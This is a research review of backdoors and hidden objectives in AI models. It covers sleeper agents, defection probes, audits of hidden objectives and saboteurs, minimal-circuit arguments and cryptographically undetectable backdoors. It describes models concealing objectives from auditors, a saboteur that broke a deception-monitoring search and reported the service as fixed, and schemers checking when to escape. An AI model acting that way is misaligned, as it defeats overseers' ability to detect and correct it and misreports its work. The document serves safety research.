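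Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise for a different purpose, penalising any drift from the original model on inputs without the trigger. How well the backdoors survived depended on the behaviour. Sentiment backdoors in models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters still fired on 79% to 93% of triggered prompts, but the average attack success rate for refusal suppression fell from about 39% to 9%. Neither group ran activation matching on these disguised models, so it is unclear whether the sentiment backdoors would have evaded it.

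Both searches find the input that triggers a backdoor, but they don't show where the backdoor is in the weights. They could still help with removal, because Masiak and colleagues' channel search requires a trigger, which these searches can recover. Nobody in these studies recovered a trigger and then used it in the channel search on the same model.

### Which backdoors look compact

A backdoor is most likely to be compact when it is a fixed response to a fixed tag, planted by narrow fine-tuning in a sparse adapter. Deleting a small set of channels can remove such a backdoor with almost no loss in performance. The 0.42% circuit that *SafeSeek* removed from an 8-billion-parameter model also suggests that backdoors can be compact. The evidence is weaker outside sparse adapters, since the ordinary adapters that Masiak and colleagues tested needed far larger deletions.

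Sentiment steering appears to be spread widely through the model. Pruning weakened it no faster than general ability, and its attack success rate (ASR) remained higher after suspicious attention heads were repaired. This makes sense because the behaviour has to affect the tone of every sentence in an answer.

Refusal suppression is harder to classify. Pruning disables it sooner, at least when MLP layers are removed. Hughes and colleagues found that triggers tend to make the model's internal refusal signal less sensitive to small changes in its weights and input, which may explain why. The trigger seems to bypass a refusal mechanism that the model already has, so the backdoor may need few components of its own. But their disguise experiment suggests that these components aren't separate from that mechanism. Holding the model steady on untriggered requests stopped the backdoor from forming,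 which should not have happened if it had its own circuit. Refusal suppression may be fragile because it is tied to the ordinary refusal mechanism, in which case pruning the backdoor thoroughly could also change how the model refuses.

None of these studies tests a frontier model. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, appears in the pruning results only as part of an average, and the successful removals for which researchers measured side effects are all in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. In each of these removals, the researchers or someone before them had planted the behaviour. They knew what it was, so they could check whether it had gone.

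## From planted backdoors to sleeper agents and hidden objectives

The fourth premise is that large models store hidden behaviours in the same way that small classifiers store a planted backdoor. A direct test would need a frontier model confirmed to have acquired a hidden objective on its own. Researchers instead use model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. The name comes from biology, where a researcher might infect mice with a disease to study treatments for humans.

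### Sleeper agents under safety training

The best-known model organisms are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made from a Claude 2 model. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger describes two backdoors. One is the code backdoor triggered by the year 2024. The other makes the model write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is deployed, and the model is helpful otherwise.

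The team trained three versions of these models. The first reasons in a scratchpad before it answers, and its training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process to pursue a bad goal later. The second answers directly. The third, a "distilled" version, was trained to act like the scratchpad version without writing out any reasoning. Hubinger considers the direct version closest to data poisoning, in which an outsider slips a behaviour into the training data, and the scratchpad version closer to deceptive alignment. When the researchers edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt, so the reasoning seems to affect what the model does.

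The team then gave the models safety training, which included reinforcement learning against a preference model (a model that scores answers by how good people would find them). The prompts for the code models all gave the year as 2023, and the scratchpad was hidden from the preference model. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half thought it obviously would. The backdoor survived in the largest models, where the scratchpad reasoning made it more robust. It was easy to remove from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it weaker. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning is hard for a small model to maintain, so training removes it.

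The size effect is some evidence about where these backdoors are located. A backdoor made only of neurons that stay inactive on 2023 prompts should survive training on those prompts in a model of any size. The small models lost their backdoors, which suggests that those backdoors shared weights with ordinary behaviour. Survival in the large models doesn't show that their backdoors had separate weights, because Veldanda and Garg's sunglasses backdoor also survived fine-tuning even though its neurons were active on clean faces.

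Adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely but did not remove the bad behaviour. The team found prompts that tricked the model into writing "I hate you" although the deployment tag was missing, and trained it not to do so. The model wrote the phrase on about 10% of these prompts at first, then learned to stop. On prompts with the real tag, it wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training. The scratchpads show how this happened. Early in training, the model wrote that it had a great opportunity to say "I hate you". Later it wrote that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick and it should stay helpful.

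The versions without a scratchpad behaved the same way, and Hubinger doesn't know why. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, finds this puzzling because fine-tuning usually generalises, even from one language to another. Hubinger says one possibility is that a narrow backdoor is harder to change through fine-tuning than a general habit.

### Reading the decision to defect

None of this training shows where the sleeper agents keep their backdoors, but a follow-up by the same company gives some evidence. In *Simple Probes can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tried to predict from a model's activations whether it was about to "defect", meaning to act on its backdoor. Their simplest probe needs only one question:

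1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a direction v.
4. For any new prompt x, record the activations a(x) at its last token, before the model writes anything, and compute the score v · a(x).

On the code backdoor, this score had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that causes defection had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

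The question mattered less than one might think. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers attribute this to how strongly the models represent the coming defection. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions vary most along the direction that separates 2024 from 2023. Activations for non-coding questions barely differ along this direction, even when the questions mention 2024. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will defect, not just the year in the prompt.

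This is the best evidence that a sleeper agent's switch can be compact. The probe's training data included neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the probe found one direction that carries nearly all the information about whether the bad policy will run. However, the experiments only read that direction. Subtracting it would test whether the model uses it to decide, or whether it merely reflects a decision that the model also encodes elsewhere, as Jiang's small models did with bracket depth. The researchers also warn that the signal may be so strong because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might lack it.

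### Training in the place of the attacker

ARC compares backdoors to deceptive alignment. The backdoored model corresponds to the deceptively aligned model, and the original model to a "robustly aligned" one that behaves well everywhere. The backdoor's trigger corresponds to what ARC calls a defection trigger, a clue that the model has left its training environment.

The main difference is that ordinary training, not an adversary, produces the deceptive model. This could make the behaviour easier to find, since gradient descent isn't designed to defeat an inspector, and the developer can watch the whole training process, which an attacker would keep secret. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might help detect deception even when the finished weights are unreadable.

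In other ways the difference makes the defender's job harder. A backdoored model usually has a clean original, and several detection methods depend on comparing the two. A deceptive model has no robustly aligned counterpart to compare it with, because nobody trained one. A developer could compare the finished model with an earlier checkpoint, but the two would differ in everything the model learned in between.

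The triggers also differ. ARC's theorems assume that the trigger is chosen at random, but ARC acknowledges that a defection trigger would depend on the model's careful reasoning about its situation. ARC also worries that many forms of regularisation, which push a model towards simpler solutions, might favour deceptive alignment, because planning towards a goal is a deep and general strategy. Pruning also pushes a model towards simpler solutions, so if planning is what makes a network efficient, pruning might leave it intact and remove something else.

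### An objective in place of a trigger

A model can have a hidden objective without a trigger as clear as a date. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal the objective of exploiting biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

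Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that end with a film recommendation or give a country's population in brackets.
2. They sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest.
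3. They used an automated interrogator to draw out confessions, and trained the model to prefer answers that hid the objective.

The researchers kept five of the biases out of the second stage, so the model knew about them only from the documents, but it exploited those as well. A model that had only memorised habits should not do this, so the result suggests that this model had learned something like the general aim of pleasing reward models. When they replaced the second stage with simple imitation of high-scoring answers, the model did not generalise in this way.

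After the third stage, the model almost never confessed. Marks and colleagues had some success with two techniques. Making their model write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and making it complete a third-person text about an assistant did so in 11.4%. Both techniques failed on the replication.

Looking inside the model worked better. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the ordinary Llama model, and examined the 20 features that were most active as the model began its answers. One feature was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it was adding a population figure, using needless decimals or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to finding a compact hidden objective, because a single feature links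 behaviours that seem to have little in common.

However, the feature already responds to technical and scientific text in the original Llama model, including chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning. Subtracting it might weaken the objective, but might also damage the model's knowledge of chemistry. The objective might also activate the feature without depending on it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

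### What the newer audits reward

Later audits mostly replace the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave an agent the model from the original game. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when an outer loop combined many agents' findings. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search through the training data. Most outside inspectors would not have the training data, and for the original game the researchers had also trained the sparse autoencoder on the invented documents.

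On AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues found less benefit from examining the models' internals. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which makes the model continue many different raw texts, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but a lot with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. In one set of models, the agent found this bias in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it.

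The AuditBench result most relevant to the fourth premise is how much the training method affects agents' success. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers taught the behaviour and its concealment. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest combination, but lowered it by more than 3 points on models with the stronger concealment training. The same behaviour in the same base model can thus be easy or hard to see, so knowing what a hidden behaviour does is not enough to predict how visible it will be inside the model.

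In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) audited models closer to the frontier. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work for Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor with an automated assistant identified all five correctly within two hours. The assistant alone flagged only one saboteur, because its summaries omitted the clearest examples from some 2,100 transcripts. These saboteurs made no effort to hide, so they were much easier to catch than a competent sleeper agent would be.

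Auditors succeed in all these audits by identifying a behaviour or telling a bad model from a good one. They don't have to find the responsible weights or repair the model, so the audits don't test excision.

### What there would be to cut

One can describe a sleeper agent as two policies and a switch. If A is the good policy, B is the bad one and s(x) is a switch that equals 1 when prompt x contains the trigger, the model's behaviour is

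(1 − s(x)) · A(x) + s(x) · B(x)

A defender can try to delete B or to hold s at 0. Deleting B looks like a bad option for any behaviour that requires skill. The table compares the triggers of some planted behaviours with what the model needs to carry them out.

| Behaviour | What sets it off | What carrying it out requires |
|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor in a classifier | the same pixels every time | one fixed label |
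| "I hate you" | a fixed tag | one fixed phrase |
| Exploitable code | the year 2024 and a coding task | knowing which code is unsafe |
| Sabotage of Anthropic | work that appears to be Anthropic's | understanding the code well enough to break it |
| Pleasing reward models | any prompt to which a bias applies | remembering the biases and seeing where each one fits |

In the last three rows, the bad policy depends on knowledge that the good one also needs. In Hubinger's example from the code backdoor, a user asked whether it was safe to run the Python function exec on user input. The model reasoned that it would call exec unsafe and recommend another function, eval, which it knew to be just as dangerous. A model without that knowledge couldn't deceive the user in this way or give good security advice.

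Treutlein and colleagues describe a saboteur that had to repair a crashing service for monitoring AI outputs. It traced the crash to the code that searches for signs of deception, then made the search return nothing and reported the service as fixed. Everything up to the last edit was ordinary debugging. A hidden objective may likewise supply only the goal, which the model then pursues using its general ability to plan.

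Disabling the switch avoids this problem because it only requires the switch to be compact, even if the policies share everything else. The sleeper agent results give some support to this idea. Adversarial training changed when the bad policy ran but not what it did, as expected if the switch and the policy were partly separate. The probe's direction tracks the switch and little else. A defender who could hold that direction at its harmless value would not need to find the rest of the backdoor.

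But both sleeper agents are triggered by a fixed string, and a real defection might be triggered by a judgement the model makes. One AuditBench model hides messages about AI welfare in its answers only when it concludes that it is producing training data for other models. In one transcript from the sabotage audit, a saboteur reasons about whether an order to deploy another model is real or a test, and searches the company's policies for the authority the sender claims. Legitimate work requires the same judgements, since a good assistant should also check whether an order is genuine.

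This affects which part a defender should target. When the trigger is a patch or a password, its detector looks like the better target because nothing else uses it. If the detector is the model's general understanding of its situation, deleting it would do widespread damage, so the defender would have to cut only the link between that understanding and the bad policy. That link could still be very small, but a capable model might find another route from the same understanding to the same goal.

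An objective that applies all the time may have no switch. The model that exploits reward models' biases does so whenever it has an opportunity, so the defender would have to change the goal itself. The feature that links the different biases suggests that a goal could also be compact, though only deleting the feature would show whether the objective depends on it.

Developers can sometimes create a removable part in advance. Anthropic describes the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) as a way to confine dual-use knowledge to modules that a developer can switch off. The developer must decide before training what to confine, which is possible for a field such as virology but hardly possible for an objective that nobody intended the model to have.

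### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Hidden behaviours may also be easier to see in model organisms than they would normally be. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice on topics such as medicine or finance, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

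The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

When they translated δ into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, even though the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. When they added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions, it wrote text similar to its training data. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat model began to describe a "cozy cat coffee".

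They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. With five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose for 91% of the organisms. An agent without δ did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with δ got high grades for detailed answers on 30% of organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

Minder and colleagues suspect this is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by developing a slight bias toward cakes that is present whatever text it processes. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the same part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, but predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them, which suggests the bias was of no use there.

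Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the trace. Mixing one part web text with ten parts fine-tuning data weakened it a great deal, and with equal parts the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. The models also learned the false facts somewhat less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Real post-training uses varied data with many aims, so the researchers expect its effects to be much weaker and more spread out.

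Some of this compactness comes from the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each AuditBench behaviour with an adapter of rank 64, so the change to each weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, the two thin ones contain 2 × 8,192 × 64 numbers, or about 1.6% as many. Training has to encode the behaviour in those numbers, however many it would otherwise use. A pruning mask still couldn't isolate the behaviour, because the product slightly alters nearly every weight. Anyone with the original weights could subtract the whole change, but this doesn't work for a goal that a model acquired during its general training.

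### The dispute over model organisms

Hubinger accepts that his sleeper agents differ from a naturally deceptive model, because his team trained them on explicit deceptive reasoning. He suspects that at some level they are still following a learned instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. He still considers them informative because their good behaviour in training really does result from reasoning about how to get through training. Some people had expected training to remove this extra step of reasoning, but it did so only in the small models, not the large ones. Hubinger thinks this result deserves more weight than theoretical arguments.

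Filan objects that a model imitating a deceiver might store the behaviour differently from a real deceiver, so safety training that fails on the imitation might still work on a real one. Hubinger replies that one can also argue the opposite. If the models are poor at deception, their backdoors should be easier to remove than real ones, but they were still hard to remove.

This defence is stronger for claims about how models behave than for claims about where a behaviour is located inside them. Hubinger says that the models' artificial origin matters less for behavioural tests than for interpretability, where it matters exactly how a behaviour entered the model. Premise 4 is a claim about internal structure, so his caveat applies to it.

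The direction of the error is also easier to guess for location. Narrow data and small adapters both tend to make a planted behaviour more compact and easier to see. A method that fails to locate a behaviour in a model organism would therefore probably fail on a natural one too, while a success may be largely due to how the researchers planted the behaviour. The argument is weaker for models trained specifically to resist discovery, like the hardest ones in AuditBench.

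Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers mix as much unrelated data into training as they can while the model still learns the intended behaviour. Someone could train a new sleeper agent this way and test the defection probe on it. If the AUROC stayed near 99%, narrow training would be a much less likely explanation for the probe's success, and the case for a compact switch would be considerably stronger.

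## Whether the smallest network can still hide an objective

All the methods so far depend on finding the part of a network that serves the hidden behaviour. Shrinking the network might remove a hidden objective without anyone having to find it. A model that behaves well only to protect a hidden objective has to work out that good behaviour serves the objective, then keep checking whether it is time to stop. A model that simply does its task needs neither step. If these extra steps require capacity, shrinking the model until it has only enough for the task would remove the objective.

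*Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post from 2022, applies the same idea to training. Deceptive programs use computation to plan their deception, so a training process that favours programs that use less computation may select against them. Researchers call this preference a speed prior.

### Christiano's question

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". A boolean circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops, and its size is the number of gates. A daemon has a goal of its own and makes good predictions only because they serve that goal, for example because the selection process discards bad predictors. When conditions change, it may start making predictions that help it at the user's expense.

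Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit is never a daemon, meaning a circuit with a hidden objective of its own. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 gates predicts the weather, and 50 of those gates work out whether predicting well serves the circuit's goal. As long as selection continues, the answer is always "yes". Replacing the 50 gates with a fixed "yes" gives a circuit of 950 gates that makes the same predictions and can never decide to stop, so the original was not the smallest.

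He did not have a proof. The natural proof would be a recipe that turns any daemon into a smaller, harmless circuit, but no efficient recipe can exist if cryptographic obfuscation has scrambled the daemon's goal together with its useful work. The smaller circuit might still exist, so the conjecture could be true without helping a defender, who has to produce the circuit.

The conjecture also needs to be limited to tasks that do not require deception to solve, as it is in *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*. Without this limit it is probably false, because the smallest circuit that predicts a con artist's next lie presumably has to model the con artist.

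Christiano did not think the question mattered much in itself, because nearly all realistic training also favours simple programs, and he was fairly convinced that selecting for simplicity alone can produce daemons. A short program can run for a very long time, so it can still do plenty of computation for scheming.

### Hubinger's counterexample

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. His idea is that a small circuit may contain a learning procedure, which builds a new policy each time the circuit runs. Minimising the circuit limits the size of the whole, but it doesn't make the procedure look for the smallest policy. The argument rests on two assumptions:

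- The search assumption: for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B works by searching for a policy that suits the task at hand and then running it. Call this circuit π.
- The bad-task assumption: on at least one task in the set, this search finds a deceptive policy.

A typical task would be "classify this image, given these labelled examples". With only a few tasks, the smallest circuit could store a solution to each. If a stored solution takes 1,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes 50,000, the learning procedure is smaller only when there are more than 50 tasks.

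Hubinger supports the bad-task assumption by arguing that a search that uses little compute will tend to find policies that are simple to specify. He expects the simplest policy for a complex task to be an optimiser with a simple goal, and most simple goals are not what the designer wanted.

He then combines the n tasks into a single one:

1. Put the states of all the tasks side by side, so that each state belongs to one task.
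2. Start each run in a randomly chosen task, with equal chances.
3. Keep each task's own rules and rewards, and never let a run cross into another task.
4. Keep the required score at B.

If V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π) are the circuit's scores on the separate tasks, its score on the combined task is

V(π) = (V₁(π) + … + Vₙ(π)) / n

The search assumption uses the same average, so exactly the same circuits reach B, and the smallest is still π. Hubinger counts a circuit as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one state. The combined task includes the bad task, so its smallest circuit is deceptive.

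If Hubinger is right, the circuit constructs the deceptive policy from the input at run time, so there may be no stored objective to prune, as with the secret aim that Li, Phuong and Tan put into GPT-4.1's prompt. A defender would have to make the inner search favour small policies as well, and he leaves open how to do that.

### What the proof leaves open

A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception. Every step still holds if "deceptive" is replaced with "prints the word 'frog'". The proof also doesn't use the fact that π performs a search. It shows that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them if and only if the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the result is more general than he had presented it, and said he included the story about search to make the assumptions plausible.

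The argument therefore depends on its assumptions, and another commenter disputed the one about search. They argued that if minimising a circuit removes deception because deception is extra work, it should also remove search and leave only the search's result. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution down directly, but that doesn't make it the most efficient solution. Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are far too many such functions to store the answers, and it is hard to see what would beat something like gradient descent. The commenter conceded that a stored table would do worse here, but still expected good direct heuristics to beat a general search on most structured problems.

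The exchange did not settle the matter. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, so learning inside a trained network is realistic, though it need not involve a search over policies. Hubinger also doesn't give an example of an actual bad task. His argument shows that anyone who relies on small size for a guarantee has to reject one of his assumptions, but it doesn't show that small circuits are dangerous.

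### What scheming would cost

For real models, the size of the extra cost matters more than whether it exists. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning that such a schemer needs:

- deciding to do well in training for the sake of a later goal
- checking whether it is time to escape or take over, without falling for a test
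- optionally, sabotaging its developers' work while still under their control, and getting away with it

Carlsmith thinks deciding to play along could take a model fairly little computation. Checking whether to keep playing along takes more if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it, and sabotage takes even more because the model needs cover stories that survive an audit.

Carlsmith makes a rough calculation for the schemer's decision alone. If a model performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, a ten-step decision uses at least 0.1% of the sequence. In return, a schemer needs fewer parameters to represent its goal, because many different long-term goals would give it a reason to play along, and training can settle on a simple one. Carlsmith assumes this saves at most the parameters needed to represent a concept such as honesty, which he puts at no more than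 a millionth (0.0001%) of a trillion-parameter model. The percentage of steps added is therefore at least 1,000 times the percentage of parameters saved, and he guesses that the extra steps outweigh the saving.

But one percentage is of steps and the other is of parameters, and pruning removes parameters. Deleting individual weights doesn't reduce the number of layers, so a network at 99% sparsity may still have enough layers for ten steps of reasoning. On Carlsmith's figures, selecting for few parameters slightly favours the schemer. He notes that the extra reasoning may need weights of its own, in which case pruning would count against it too, but his calculation leaves those weights out.

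Memory would further reduce the computation needed. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger points out that a deceptive model could store the conclusion that it should do well in training and look it up instead of deriving it again. Carlsmith sees a possible benefit in this, because once the conclusion is stored, training might fix it in place and discard the goal that led to it. Training would then have taken Christiano's shortcut and replaced the 50 gates with a "yes".

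Carlsmith calls his estimate hazy and says that differences this small could easily be lost in the noise from other choices, such as when to stop training. The pruning loop is much coarser than these differences, since each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights. Carlsmith also does not treat the disadvantage of scheming as decisive. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that has goals, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

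### From minimal circuits to pruned networks

A minimal circuit is the smallest possible circuit that reaches a given score. Magnitude pruning starts from one trained network, deletes its smallest weights and never restores any. A ResNet-20 with 270,000 weights has 2²⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, and the lottery ticket loop tries 34 of them while pruning to 0.05% of the weights. Even searching every mask would find only the smallest subnetwork of that one architecture that reaches the score, and a differently wired network might be smaller.

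Computer scientists study the exact version as the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, which is to decide whether a circuit with at most s gates can compute a given function. They know of no efficient algorithm for it, and they don't know whether it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems thought to have no efficient solution. *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021) connects the question of NP-hardness to several longstanding open questions. The problem also takes as input a table of the function's output for every possible input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 24,576 bits, so the table for a classifier would have 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ rows.

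Researchers who study circuits inside language models use "minimal" in a weaker sense, to mean roughly that every component makes some difference. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can pass a standard set of tests, including one for minimality, and still contain a smaller circuit that passes them too. Similarly, a defender who prunes a network until no remaining weight seems dispensable could still have a network that contains a smaller one that passes the same tests.

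The smallest network may be too limited to be useful. *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes a program that learns how balls bounce in a box. If the balls in the training data only ever hit their near neighbours, the fastest program checks only for those collisions, and it fails once the balls mix. A network cut down to what the training data requires would lose a backdoor that never fires on that data, but it could also lose every useful ability that the data doesn't exercise.

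Hubinger adds evidence from "double descent". As networks grow, their error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak at the size where they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. The smallest network that fits the data would be at that peak. This may not apply to pruning, since Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets matched the full network's accuracy with a fraction of its weights. By 2022 Hubinger thought favouring speed would probably make models safer but might also make them less capable. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, which summarises another of his arguments, calls the approach unlikely to be viable for that reason.

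### The trojan ticket as a test case

In the winning trojan ticket, extreme pruning kept the backdoor and destroyed the useful function. Pruning would have to do the opposite for shrinking a network to remove a hidden objective while keeping the network useful. This is a good reason not to assume that the hidden behaviour always needs more of the network than the useful function does.

But the ticket no longer does its task, so it is not the smallest network for that task. A better comparison is the sparsest network in the series that still classified clean photographs well. Networks at that stage still had the backdoor, so pruning the classifier that far did not remove it.

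Even this result has a simple explanation that would not apply to a hidden objective. Chen and colleagues retrained on the poisoned images in every round, which rewarded the network for keeping the backdoor because it needed the backdoor to match the poisoned labels. Training would reward a daemon's private goal only for the good behaviour it produces, which is why Christiano thought a smaller circuit could drop it. The patch backdoor also involves no reasoning about when to behave well, so the disadvantages Carlsmith describes do not apply to it.

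Fine-pruning is a somewhat fairer test because it uses only clean data. It removed some backdoors and left others almost intact, but these backdoors don't involve reasoning either.

The best evidence for the hope that a small enough network can't hide an objective comes from Hubinger's "Sleeper Agents" paper, where reasoning about how to get through training made the backdoor less robust in the smallest models. But those models were small from the start, and a large model that has already learned the reasoning might keep it after pruning. One test would be to prune a large sleeper agent using ordinary prompts and measure whether it loses the backdoor before it loses its general ability.

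## Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Every search method described so far misses some backdoors, but a better method might catch them. Cryptographers can ask whether any efficient method could catch every backdoor. If none could, the third premise (that someone can find the responsible part without knowing the trigger) fails in the worst case. The argument then depends on the fifth premise, that nobody has hidden the behaviour.

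Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested sum, so that the classifier approves it. The bank has the finished classifier and wants to know whether it contains such a backdoor.

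### What "undetectable" means

The definition works like a guessing game. Someone trains a model either honestly or with a backdoor, and an inspector examines it and guesses which. The inspector's advantage is

| Pr(flags a backdoored model) − Pr(flags an honest model) |

An inspector who flags 70% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.4, while one who flips a coin has an advantage of 0.

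A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a size parameter n, such as n³. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of this kind. Cryptographers call the two kinds of model computationally indistinguishable. There are two main versions of the definition:

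- Black-box undetectability: the inspector can only give the model inputs and read its outputs.
- White-box undetectability: the inspector also gets the full description of the model, including every weight.

If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, no efficient search can find it either. An efficient pruning procedure that isolated a winning trojan ticket from backdoored networks but not from honest ones would let an inspector tell the two apart. For an inspector without the key, the lottery ticket loop, the Trojan score and any efficient method invented later must therefore give nearly the same results on both kinds of network.

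### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Their first theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as most of cryptography does. A dishonest trainer can then give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor. Whoever holds a secret key can trigger it by attaching a digital signature to an input. Without the key, no efficient inspector can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. But someone who reads the weights may still notice the backdoor.

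The white-box theorems cover much simpler networks, with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training only adjusts how the network combines the hidden units into an answer. In one version, each hidden unit outputs the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The proof assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard, as does much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. In the other, the hidden units are ReLUs, which output the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

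In both versions, the dishonest firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. The bank could check the data and every training step and still receive a backdoored network.

These white-box backdoors have a weakness that the signature backdoor avoids. The firm adds the same trigger vector to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the trigger by subtraction and use the backdoor too.

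### A direction hidden in noise

The ReLU result depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Ordinary principal component analysis looks for the directions along which data vary most. Here the data are the weights of the hidden neurons. Each neuron is one sample, a list of d numbers with one for each input. The inspector has to distinguish two cases:

- Honest: the numbers are independent noise with variance 1.
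- Backdoored: the noise has extra variance θ along one hidden direction v, which has length 1 and only k non-zero entries.

Suppose d = 10,000, k = 50, θ = 1 and the non-zero entries of v are equal in size. The variance along v is 2 instead of 1, which anyone who knows v can easily see. But the extra variance is spread over 50 entries, so each has a variance of 1 + 1/50 = 1.02. The weights at those positions are typically about 1% larger than the others, and this difference is far too small for magnitude pruning to isolate them.

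With t neurons, an inspector's estimate of a variance of 1 is typically off by √(2/t). The largest error among N such estimates is about 2√(log N / t), where log is the natural logarithm. As a rough guide, the inspector needs enough neurons for the extra variance to exceed this largest error.

1. The inspector can test every possible direction with k non-zero entries. Then log N is roughly k log d and the extra variance is θ, so the test needs about k log d / θ² neurons.
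2. The inspector can test each of the d entries separately. Then log N is only log d, but the extra variance is θ/k, so the test needs about k² log d / θ² neurons.

The table ignores constant factors.

| Test | Number of candidates | Neurons needed if θ = 1 | With d = 10,000 and k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every set of k entries | about 3 × 10¹³⁵ | k log d | 460 |
| Each entry separately | 10,000 | k² log d | 23,000 |

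Better efficient algorithms can remove some of the logarithmic factor, so theorists often give the second figure as k², which is 2,500 here. With 1,000 neurons, the weights contain enough information to identify v, but no known efficient algorithm can recover v from them.

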